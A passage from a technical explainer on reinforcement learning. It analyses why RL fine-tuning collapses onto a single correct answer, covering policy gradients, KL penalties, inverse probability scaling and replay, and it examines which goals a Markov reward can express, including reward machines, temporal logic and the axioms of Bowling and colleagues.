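$$e^{-z_1}\, \dot z_1 = e^{-z_2}\, \dot z_2,$$

and so $e^{-z_1} - e^{-z_2}$ never changes. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this quantity is $2.5 - 5 = -2.5$. Multiplying by $e^{z_1}$ and rearranging gives

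$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = 1 + 2.5\, e^{z_1}.$$

The first logit rises without limit, so the first outcome does eventually dominate. But the logit rises more and more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer here equals the probability of the wrong one, which training steadily reduces.

To find the late growth rate, write $w = e^{z_1}$. The three logits always have the same sum, so the product of their exponentials stays at $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.032$. As $w$ grows, $e^{z_2}$ approaches 0.4, so $e^{z_3}$ is about $0.08/w$ and the wrong outcome has probability of about $0.08/w^2$. Then $\dot w \approx w \times 0.08/w^2 = 0.08/w$, which gives $w \approx 0.4\sqrt{t}$ and a ratio of roughly $\sqrt{t}$. The full solution is:

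| Ratio of first to second | Training time | First outcome | Second outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 96 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 9,990 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

One unit of time is about ten average updates with a learning rate of 0.1. At first, the second outcome gains probability from the wrong one. Going from a ratio of 10 to a ratio of 100 takes about a hundred times as long as all the training before it. A developer who stops when accuracy levels off would therefore see a strong preference but not a complete collapse.

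The equation describes average updates, which would keep two outcomes with exactly equal probabilities equal, but real training uses random samples. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a choice between several equally good options and one bad one under two algorithms. REINFORCE reinforces each sampled option in proportion to its reward, and GRPO is the group-based method described in the first section. The paper concludes that with small enough steps, both end up choosing a single good option with probability 1, even from an equal start, because an option that gains an early lead by chance is then sampled more often. This result applies to the limit of endless training. For GRPO, the proof also does not cover groups in which every answer is correct, which produce no update and become more common as the model improves.

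d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, on a single prompt, the average updates of two popular variants point in the same direction as the plain gradient and differ from it only in size. The variants are Dr.GRPO, which does not rescale advantages by the spread of the rewards, and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. The quantity described above is therefore conserved under both variants too.

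### Natural policy gradient keeps the ratio fixed

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable regardless of the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Natural policy gradient, a well-known alternative to plain policy gradient, is a good test of the claim about optimisation algorithms.

The plain gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient measures it by how far the probabilities move. In practice this means multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information, which for a softmax has entries $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_k$ elsewhere. The new update $x$ therefore has to satisfy

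$$p_i \Big(x_i - \sum_k p_k x_k\Big) = p_i a_i.$$

The $p_i$ cancels, leaving $x_i = a_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every outcome and has no effect on the probabilities. The log-ratio now changes at rate

$$a_i - a_j = r_i - r_j.$$

For tied outcomes this is zero, so the first two outcomes in the example keep their ratio of 2 to 1 and end up at 2/3 and 1/3, while the wrong one falls to about 0.4% by time 5. Collapse among tied outcomes therefore depends on the algorithm, and maximising expected reward does not cause it by itself.

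Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the difference in reward. This is true of the natural gradient, but their theorem is about the plain gradient. When the rewards differ, the ratio grows exponentially under the natural gradient. It grows more slowly under the plain gradient, and with just two outcomes it eventually grows only in proportion to time. In either case, the policy moves towards the outcome with the highest reward, as the designer asked.

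Neither equation describes a language model exactly. Its responses share billions of parameters, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of similar ones, and the usual optimisers rescale the gradient. The exact natural gradient is impractical to compute at that size, and developers more often use a KL penalty to try to preserve the relative probabilities of the model's responses.

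### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The best policy is

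$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective produces an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

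$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. (The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* recommends reading it that way.)

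For any two outcomes,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the outcomes keep the reference policy's proportions, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the example's initial policy is the reference, $\beta = 1$ gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.20, and $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.667, 0.333 and 0.00003. In both cases, the first outcome is twice as likely as the second. Training with the natural gradient for time $t$, starting from the reference policy, reaches exactly the optimum for $\beta = 1/t$, so it also keeps this ratio.

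Dang and colleagues prove a matching result for REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the starting policy. If training converges, the good options keep their starting proportions, so the penalty can preserve variety but not add it. The entropy bonus from the previous section instead makes tied outcomes equally likely.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress a drawback of this result. If the reference policy strongly favours one correct answer, so does the optimum, and weakening the penalty does not make the other correct answers any likelier relative to it. They also show that when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate variety. Suppose the second outcome in the example scored 1.05 instead of 1. It would become likelier than the first once $\beta$ fell below $0.05/\log 2$, or about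 0.072. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a common value, it would be about $10^{21}$ times likelier. A learned reward that slightly favours the majority's taste could therefore nearly erase minority preferences, a problem discussed in a later section.

In their main experiment on ties, they asked a model with 3 billion parameters for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer. They trained it with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. The formula for the optimum does not fully explain this, because it predicts that the model would keep its original proportions and so cannot account for the runs that settled on 2. Those runs fit better with the self-reinforcing luck in Dang and colleagues' analysis.

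GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward for every answer above a quality threshold. They pick one good answer $z$ as an anchor, usually the one the reference policy finds most likely, and give every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The extra term cancels the reference policy's preference, so all good answers are equally likely under the optimal policy. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the second outcome would earn $1 + 0.1 \log 2$, or about 1.07. Many of the runs with this reward gave 1 and 2 about equally often. But the method ignores differences in quality above the threshold, and it equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not of the ideas they express. On open-ended chat prompts with the usual KL penalty, it raised the average number of functionally different answers from 3.88 to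 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

Sinha and colleagues target the factor $p_i$ directly with inverse probability scaling. This method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one.

Taken literally, this leaves nothing to maximise. The expected value of $r_i/p_i$ is $\sum_i p_i \times r_i/p_i = \sum_i r_i$, the same for every policy. The method works because it treats the $p_i$ in the denominator as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The logits then change at rate

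$$\dot z_i = r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

which is the gradient of $\sum_k r_k \log p_k$. The changes stop when $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. In the example, the three logits start out changing at rates 0.2, 0.6 and −0.8. The second outcome catches up with the first, and the two finish at one half each.

Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward is a different goal from maximizing expected reward. When the best answers tie and everything else earns 0, it spreads probability evenly over the tied answers and also maximizes expected reward. But if one outcome earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 1/11 of the probability, and the expected reward is about 0.18, when ordinary training could reach 1. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the target, though it makes no difference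 to ordinary training. If three outcomes earn 1, 1 and 0, adding 1 to each reward changes their target probabilities from 50%, 50% and 0% to 40%, 40% and 20%.

In practice, the algorithm estimates each probability from the outcome's share of a group of sampled responses and puts a lower limit on the estimate to prevent extreme values. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct, but 12 give solution A and 4 give solution B. Ordinary GRPO would make no update. With scaling, each A scores 1.33 and each B scores 4. The average is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely.

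The method works only if the same outcome can occur more than once. If a developer counted every differently worded response as a separate outcome, each would have a share of 1/16 and the scaling would affect them all equally. Sinha and colleagues add that the method cannot be directly applied to algorithms that use a learned value function instead of group comparisons.

They first tested it on a hyper-grid, where the agent moves through a grid of two or more dimensions and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. GRPO ended up mostly in one of them despite an entropy bonus, while the scaled version covered all four. Its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions, the difference was smaller, with distances of 0.00037 for the scaled version and 0.00052 for GRPO.

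In another grid, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO found both early in training, then stopped visiting the one with fewer paths. With scaling, the agent kept visiting both, though it still used only a few of the paths to each.

HypoSpace, a benchmark for language models, has problems with several valid explanations, such as all the causal diagrams that fit a set of observations. The score is the percentage of valid explanations that the model produces over many samples. The comparison included FlowRL, another method that aims to match probabilities to rewards. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the scores were:

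| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, although the 43.9 comes from the best of fifteen combinations of group size and lower limit. The other fourteen scored between 17.6 and 42.2, all above GRPO.

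The results on molecules are harder to trust. The task was to find as many different drug-like molecules as possible with a score above a threshold. On the first version, the scaled method found 7,371, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, a standard algorithm for this kind of search. On a second version, which restricts the reactions a chemist could use to make the molecule, the scaled method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000 evaluations, but when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found its first hundred molecules after about 1,430. Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT runs probably had a problem, so the second comparison is weak evidence about scaling.

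### Measuring variety among correct answers

Counting the different correct answers in a batch of samples is a poor way to measure variety, because a model that is right more often will usually score higher even if its correct answers become more repetitive. d'Aliberti and colleagues look only at correct answers. If $q_c$ is the share of them that use solution $c$, their measure is

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

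the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions. For the two correct outcomes in the earlier table, it is 0.44 at the start, when the ratio is 2, and falls to 0.17 at a ratio of 10 and 0.02 at a ratio of 100. An even split would score 0.5.

Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem: graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, short Python functions, algebra (MathIR) and choosing ingredients for a meal or snack (PantryPlan). For each kind, a program checks the answer and identifies which solution it uses. The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on each kind of problem, and the variety of solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases.

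Leading commercial models also tend to give the same answer when several are valid. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered all 1,024 attempts at one set of colouring puzzles correctly, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same puzzle were identical. If it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, the figure would have been about 19%. The study tested only the finished model, so it is unclear how much of this repetition comes from reinforcement learning.

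### Replaying solutions the model has already found

A rare solution has little chance to recover, because training can only reinforce it when it appears. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 responses. Inverse probability scaling does not fully make up for this, because it estimates the probability from the group. One appearance in 16 gives an estimate of 1/16, so the reward is multiplied by at most 16, instead of the 100 that the true probability requires.

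d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of each correct solution the first time the model finds it, up to 16 per problem. Alongside the usual updates, they train the model to make the saved solutions more likely, giving each one equal weight. With $k$ saved solutions, this pushes the logit of each in proportion to $1/k - p_i$. If the saved solutions are all the correct ones, inverse probability scaling pushes in the same direction on average, so both methods aim for an even split. The difference is that replay does not have to wait for the solution to appear again. In a simplified model with a fixed set of saved solutions, the team proves that none of their probabilities can fall to zero.

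The table gives averages over the five kinds of problem for a model with half a billion parameters. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct.

| Training | Pass@8 | Variety among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| Dr.GRPO, 50% longer | 0.434 | 0.013 |
| Dr.GRPO with replay | 0.748 | 0.376 |

Replay improved accuracy partly because ordinary training had little to learn from. On the Python problems, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, and the rest produced no update. Replay still led on graph colouring and PantryPlan after the team tuned ordinary training for accuracy. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain in variety was less than half as large.

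Weighting the saved solutions equally also matters. When the team instead weighted them by how often the model had been finding them, the model found about 0.32 fewer extra solutions per problem across eight responses, with no clear difference in accuracy.

Replay cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds. It also needs a program that can tell one solution from another, and there is no such program for essays or advice. An even split among correct solutions may be the wrong goal anyway, since some are riskier or more expensive than others.

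The team also compared replay with KL penalties of different strengths. These are the results for the strongest, $\beta = 0.3$:

| Problem | Method | Pass@8 | Variety among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

On PantryPlan, the penalty did better on both measures. The untrained model already scored 0.91 for variety there, and the penalty preserved that variety, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

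On MathIR, the same penalty limited the model's accuracy. With $\beta = 0.3$, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, this raises the chance of success to only 2.7% per response, or about 20% over eight responses. A weaker penalty would allow higher accuracy but do less to stop training from converging on a single solution. Replay avoided the loss of accuracy, but nearly all the model's correct answers to a given problem still used the same solution.

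## "Always move in the same direction": a task that no Markov reward expresses

In the last two sections, the reward made the wanted behaviour optimal, but other behaviour tied with it. A well-chosen bonus could break those ties. For some goals no bonus helps, because any Markov reward that makes all the wanted policies optimal also makes some unwanted ones optimal.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. It can go left, right, up or down, and the designer does not mind which. The state is the robot's current cell. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and the designer wants a reward under which these four are better than all the others.

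The robot starts in a random cell of a three-by-three grid and stays put if it runs into a wall. If a reward makes "always left" optimal, then left is a best action in every cell. The same holds for the other three directions, so a reward that makes all four wanted policies optimal makes every action a best action in every cell. All $4^9 = 262{,}144$ deterministic policies are then optimal, including those that change direction from cell to cell.

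### Why optimal policies can be recombined

The same thing happens in any MDP. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward exactly when one can describe it state by state. For each state $s$ there must be a non-empty set of allowed actions $o(s)$, and the set of policies must contain every policy that uses only allowed actions, and no others. (This holds when "optimal" means best from every state, as it does if the agent may start anywhere.)

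To prove this, first take the allowed actions as given, and let the reward be 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. Policies that use only allowed actions have a return of 0, and all others have a lower return. Conversely, given a reward, the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest $Q^*$. A policy that copies one optimal policy in some states and another optimal policy elsewhere still uses only allowed actions, so it is also optimal.

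A smaller example lets us write out the numbers. A robot patrols a circuit with two junctions and passes them in turn, whichever way it goes. At each junction it can turn left or right, and the designer wants it to turn the same way at both. (If we swap the names of the two turns at the second junction, this becomes the task from the first section, in which the agent had to take A in one state and B in the other.) With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a start at the first junction, the discounted visits are 4/3 to the first junction and 2/3 to the second. Here are the returns under three rewards the designer might try, where LR means left at the first junction and right at the second:

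| Reward | LL (wanted) | RR (wanted) | LR | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every left turn | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 for left at the first junction and for right at the second | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 for every turn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each row obeys the equation from the first section: the two wanted policies have the same total as the two unwanted ones.

The same problem can arise with language models. Suppose a developer wants a model to use either British or American spelling, but the same one in every conversation. If a grader scores responses one at a time, and a model that always uses British spelling and one that always uses American spelling both get the maximum score, then a model that switches from one prompt to the next gets it too.

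The state-by-state form excludes many sets of policies. In the patrol example, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies are the optimal set for some reward. With four states and three actions, only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets are. With only one state, however, every set is expressible, so Abel and Ho (2026) overstate the 2021 theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* when they write that it holds in every finite environment. The original theorem is that some environments have inexpressible tasks.

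The designer could also let the acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues show that this makes it possible to express some tasks that the stricter requirement rules out. If the patrol robot may do anything except turn right at both junctions, the first reward in the table works, since LL, LR and RL all return more than RR. No reward makes those three exactly equal without making RR equal to them too.

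No Markov reward expresses the grid task under the relaxed version either. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. So if "always left" were not optimal, changing its action in one cell would give a better but unacceptable policy, because it would no longer always move in the same direction. "Always left" must therefore be optimal, as must the policies for the other three directions, and recombining them again makes every policy optimal.

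### Failures caused by unreachable states

The first section noted a different failure, in which no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This matters little because the two policies behave identically. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by comparing policies only through the histories they produce.

Suppose the robot always starts in the centre cell of the grid. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for any move from the centre, 1 for moving left in the cell to its left, 1 for moving up in the cell above, and so on. A robot that goes straight from the centre earns 1 at every step, and any change of direction reduces its total reward. Some unwanted policies still earn as much as the four wanted ones, but each differs from a wanted policy only in cells the robot never visits. With a random start, the four wanted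 policies all pass through the same cells, so the failure affects what the robot does.

Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or the discount doesn't make the two-state task expressible either. If both wanted policies reach both states, they can be recombined into an unwanted policy with the same value. If one of them never reaches some state, it has the same value as an unwanted policy that differs only in that state.

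### A linear programme that finds a reward or rules one out

Given a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues can test whether a suitable reward exists. As the first section explained, a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with its discounted visits as the weights. If the transitions are known, these weights are fixed numbers and the rewards are the unknowns. The requirements on the reward are then linear, and a standard solver can handle them:

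1. Compute the visits of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns.
4. Require every fringe policy to return less than they do by at least $\varepsilon$, and make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible.

If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solver has found a suitable reward. Otherwise there is none.

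For the patrol robot, LL and RR are acceptable, and both LR and RL are on the fringe. The conditions are

$$J(LL) = J(RR), \qquad J(LL) \ge J(LR) + \varepsilon, \qquad J(LL) \ge J(RL) + \varepsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $2J(LL) \ge J(LR) + J(RL) + 2\varepsilon$. But $J(LR) + J(RL) = J(LL) + J(RR) = 2J(LL)$, so $\varepsilon$ cannot be above 0. If the designer wanted a left turn at the first junction and did not care about the second, LL and LR would be acceptable. With rewards between 0 and 1, the solver could then reach $\varepsilon = 4/3$ by giving a reward of 1 for a left turn at the first junction and 0 for everything else.

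Checking the fringe is enough because a series of the single-state improvements used above leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. By the same argument, the optimal policy must be acceptable, so the series has to pass through the fringe, and every policy before that point is worse than the fringe policy it reaches. This leaves far fewer policies to check. With ten states and three actions, only 20 of the 59,049 deterministic policies differ from a given policy in one state.

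The programme runs in polynomial time, but the designer has to know the transitions and list every acceptable policy, which is far more than she usually knows when she turns to reinforcement learning. The method also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that if the rewards must come from a small fixed set, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

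A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In the paper's example, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it, and the two actions swap effects between the environments. The same task then needs a high reward for the first state in one environment and for the second state in the other. This proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each wanted action works in both environments.

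### How often random tasks are inexpressible

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues ran the linear programme on random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, using 200 sets per data point. The environments usually had four states and three actions, and the sets usually contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Expressible sets became rarer as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. More sets were expressible under the relaxed requirement, which does not demand exact ties.

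We can explain these trends by assuming that every policy reaches every state. Two policies can then form an optimal set only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so 10% of random pairs are expressible. Three policies must agree in three states and take three different actions in the fourth, which is true of about one random triple in 800. The random environments sometimes contained unreachable states, so the measured shares may differ from these figures.

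However, a random set of policies is an unusual goal. Designers usually want policies that have something in common, such as keeping away from a fire, and these goals are often easy to describe state by state. The experiment shows that there are many possible tasks that no Markov reward can express, but not how often a designer would encounter one.

A second experiment tested a reward that the programme had found. It used the small grid with a goal and a fire from the first section, where the agent had a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Abel and colleagues specified two very cautious policies as acceptable. Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a table of Q-values, quickly found one of them with the programme's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The programme's reward had an advantage in this comparison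 because it was designed to produce the two acceptable policies.

### Adding the first direction to the state

A Markov reward over grid cells cannot express this task because the robot's cell does not show which way it has been going. The designer can fix this by adding the robot's first direction to the state. Each state then consists of a cell and a memory, which is empty before the first move and afterwards holds left, right, up or down. The reward is 1 if the memory is empty or the robot moves in the remembered direction, and 0 otherwise.

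The task can now be described state by state. Any action is allowed while the memory is empty, and only the remembered direction is allowed after that. Recombining optimal policies cannot mix directions within a run, because "in this cell, having started left" and "in this cell, having started up" are different states. An optimal policy may still go left from one starting cell and up from another, since those are separate runs.

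With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that never turns gets a return of 10. One wrong move after three correct ones lowers the return by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If the designer considers a single turn a complete failure, she can add a "failed" memory state in which the reward is always zero from then on, and the same mistake lowers the return by 7.29.

Adding the memory makes the state space larger. Nine cells with five possible memories make 45 states, and a learner that stores a separate value for each state has to learn about every cell several times. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024. The agent also has to observe the memory. If it observes only its cell, the same move in the same cell will sometimes earn a reward of 1 and sometimes 0 for no visible reason, and Q-learning loses its usual guarantees.

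When a language model generates one token at a time, the state is already the whole text so far. Spelling a word the same way throughout a response therefore needs no extra memory, but doing so across separate conversations does.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine adds memory systematically. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them as events occur, and the reward depends on both the machine's state and the latest step. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that such a reward may not be Markov in the environment's states, but is Markov in pairs of environment state and machine state. Standard algorithms can therefore learn from it. The robot on the grid needs a machine with five states, one for each possible memory.

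Many practical tasks also depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an agent in an office that has to complete sub-tasks in a set order and earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 along the way. The reward machine only has to store the number of completed sub-tasks rather than the full history.

Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can count visits to a state only up to a fixed limit. Ordinary reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they cannot describe a reward with random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to handle noisy rewards.

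Another option is linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The grid task becomes the formula "always left, or always right, or always up, or always down". Each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, and the best policy is the one most likely to produce a trajectory that satisfies it.

This expresses the task exactly but makes a poor training signal. Suppose a robot intends to go left but slips with probability 0.001 at each step. Over an endless run it will almost certainly slip eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, the same as a robot that moves at random. Under a discounted reward of 1 for each move to the left, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot that rarely slips would have an expected return of 9.99 out of 10.

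*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating a goal by the rankings of policies they can produce. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Temporal logic can express some rankings that reward machines cannot, because its scores can jump, as they did for the slipping robot. But Markov rewards can easily put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, while temporal logic cannot, because each policy either satisfies the formula or fails it.

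The long-run average reward per step can also express some rankings that a Markov reward cannot, but it misses others that a Markov reward can express, because it ignores anything that happens only early on. By this comparison, neither temporal logic nor average reward is more expressive than Markov reward, since each fails on some rankings that a Markov reward can produce, although Abel and Ho list both as more expressive. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state, and some of its results would change for policies with memory.

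### The five axioms behind a Markov reward

As the first section mentioned, Bowling and colleagues tie the existence of a Markov reward to five axioms about the designer's preferences. Her preferences are between lotteries, each of which gives various histories with various probabilities. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
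- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four hold exactly when one can give each history a number, its utility $u$, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each one may depend on everything that happened before.

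The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens first and then A follows. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$. Putting the same step in front of two futures may weaken the preference between them, but it cannot reverse it. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities. A lottery that gives $t \cdot A$ with probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, and B otherwise, must be as good as the one with A and B swapped.)

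The reward follows in one line. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

This is the usual formula for a discounted return, with $u(t)$ as the reward for step $t$. So a Markov reward can express any preferences that satisfy all five axioms. Conversely, any ranking by expected discounted return satisfies all five.

The same-direction task breaks only the fifth axiom. The first four hold if we give a utility of 1 to histories that keep to one direction and 0 to the rest. Let A be a left turn at the patrol robot's second junction and B a right turn. A is better if the robot turned left at the first junction, and B is better if it turned right. The fifth axiom would therefore require A to be both better and worse than B when we compare them without a first turn. If the state records the first turn, "turn left, having started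 left" and "turn left, having started right" become different steps and can have different rewards.

### Is the reward hypothesis settled?

Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the reward hypothesis, and in one sense they do. Their theorem lets anyone who thinks a goal has no Markov reward look for the axiom that the goal breaks. The theorem does not show that sensible goals always obey the axioms, and critics of the hypothesis dispute that they do. David Abel, one of Bowling's coauthors, is also among the critics.

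In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be measured on a common scale, and the same might be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Finding the two incomparable is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent would choose the breakfast if it were made slightly better, just as a tiny bonus breaks a tie between two actions. Someone who finds them incomparable may still have no preference then.

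A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an agent facing both options has to do something, and its choices will look like a ranking. But that ranking comes from the person who wrote the numbers, and the designer may never have held it. Some versions of utility theory don't assume completeness, but they don't assign a single number to each outcome.

The same paper notes that independence conflicts with the Allais paradox. In a common version, people first choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain million first and then the chance of \$5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so independence requires people who prefer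 the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million.

Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by arguing that people who behave irrationally may still have goals they could state rationally. This argument is convincing when people see their choice as a mistake and want to correct it, but less convincing when someone understands the conflict and still prefers the certain million.

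Continuity is also open to challenge. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences without continuity. These lead to several rewards in strict order of priority. A later section discusses such rewards and safety limits, which can break independence.

### Goals that depend on luck or on what the agent could do

When a designer dislikes variance, the best action can depend on past luck. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If the first two outcomes are equally likely, and the designer scores a policy by its average total minus three times the variance, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. The cautious policy of choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. No policy that ignores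 the first reward can match this, so no Markov reward on the original state makes the cautious policy optimal without also making worse ones optimal. Recording the first reward in the state allows a reward that does, but no reward reproduces the designer's full ranking. She prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, yet an even chance of 2 or 1 scores 0.75, less than a certain 1, which violates independence. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious by finding a new reward whose return is a curved function of the old return, unless she relies on some trajectories being impossible in her environment.

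The instruction "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. An ordinary reward is enough in a single known environment, where the designer can list the states with no way back, such as the rooms behind a self-locking door, and penalise entering them. That list would be wrong in a building with different doors, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses a task of this kind in every environment. This failure is weaker than that of the same-direction task, but it matters when the designer does not know the environment or when the agent moves from a simulation to the real world. Skalse and Abate suggest having the agent learn a second value function for getting back to the start, and reducing the main task's reward wherever that value is low. They have not tested the method,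 and early in training the agent would rely on poor estimates of which states it can return from.

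## Treasure against time: what a weighted sum of objectives leaves out

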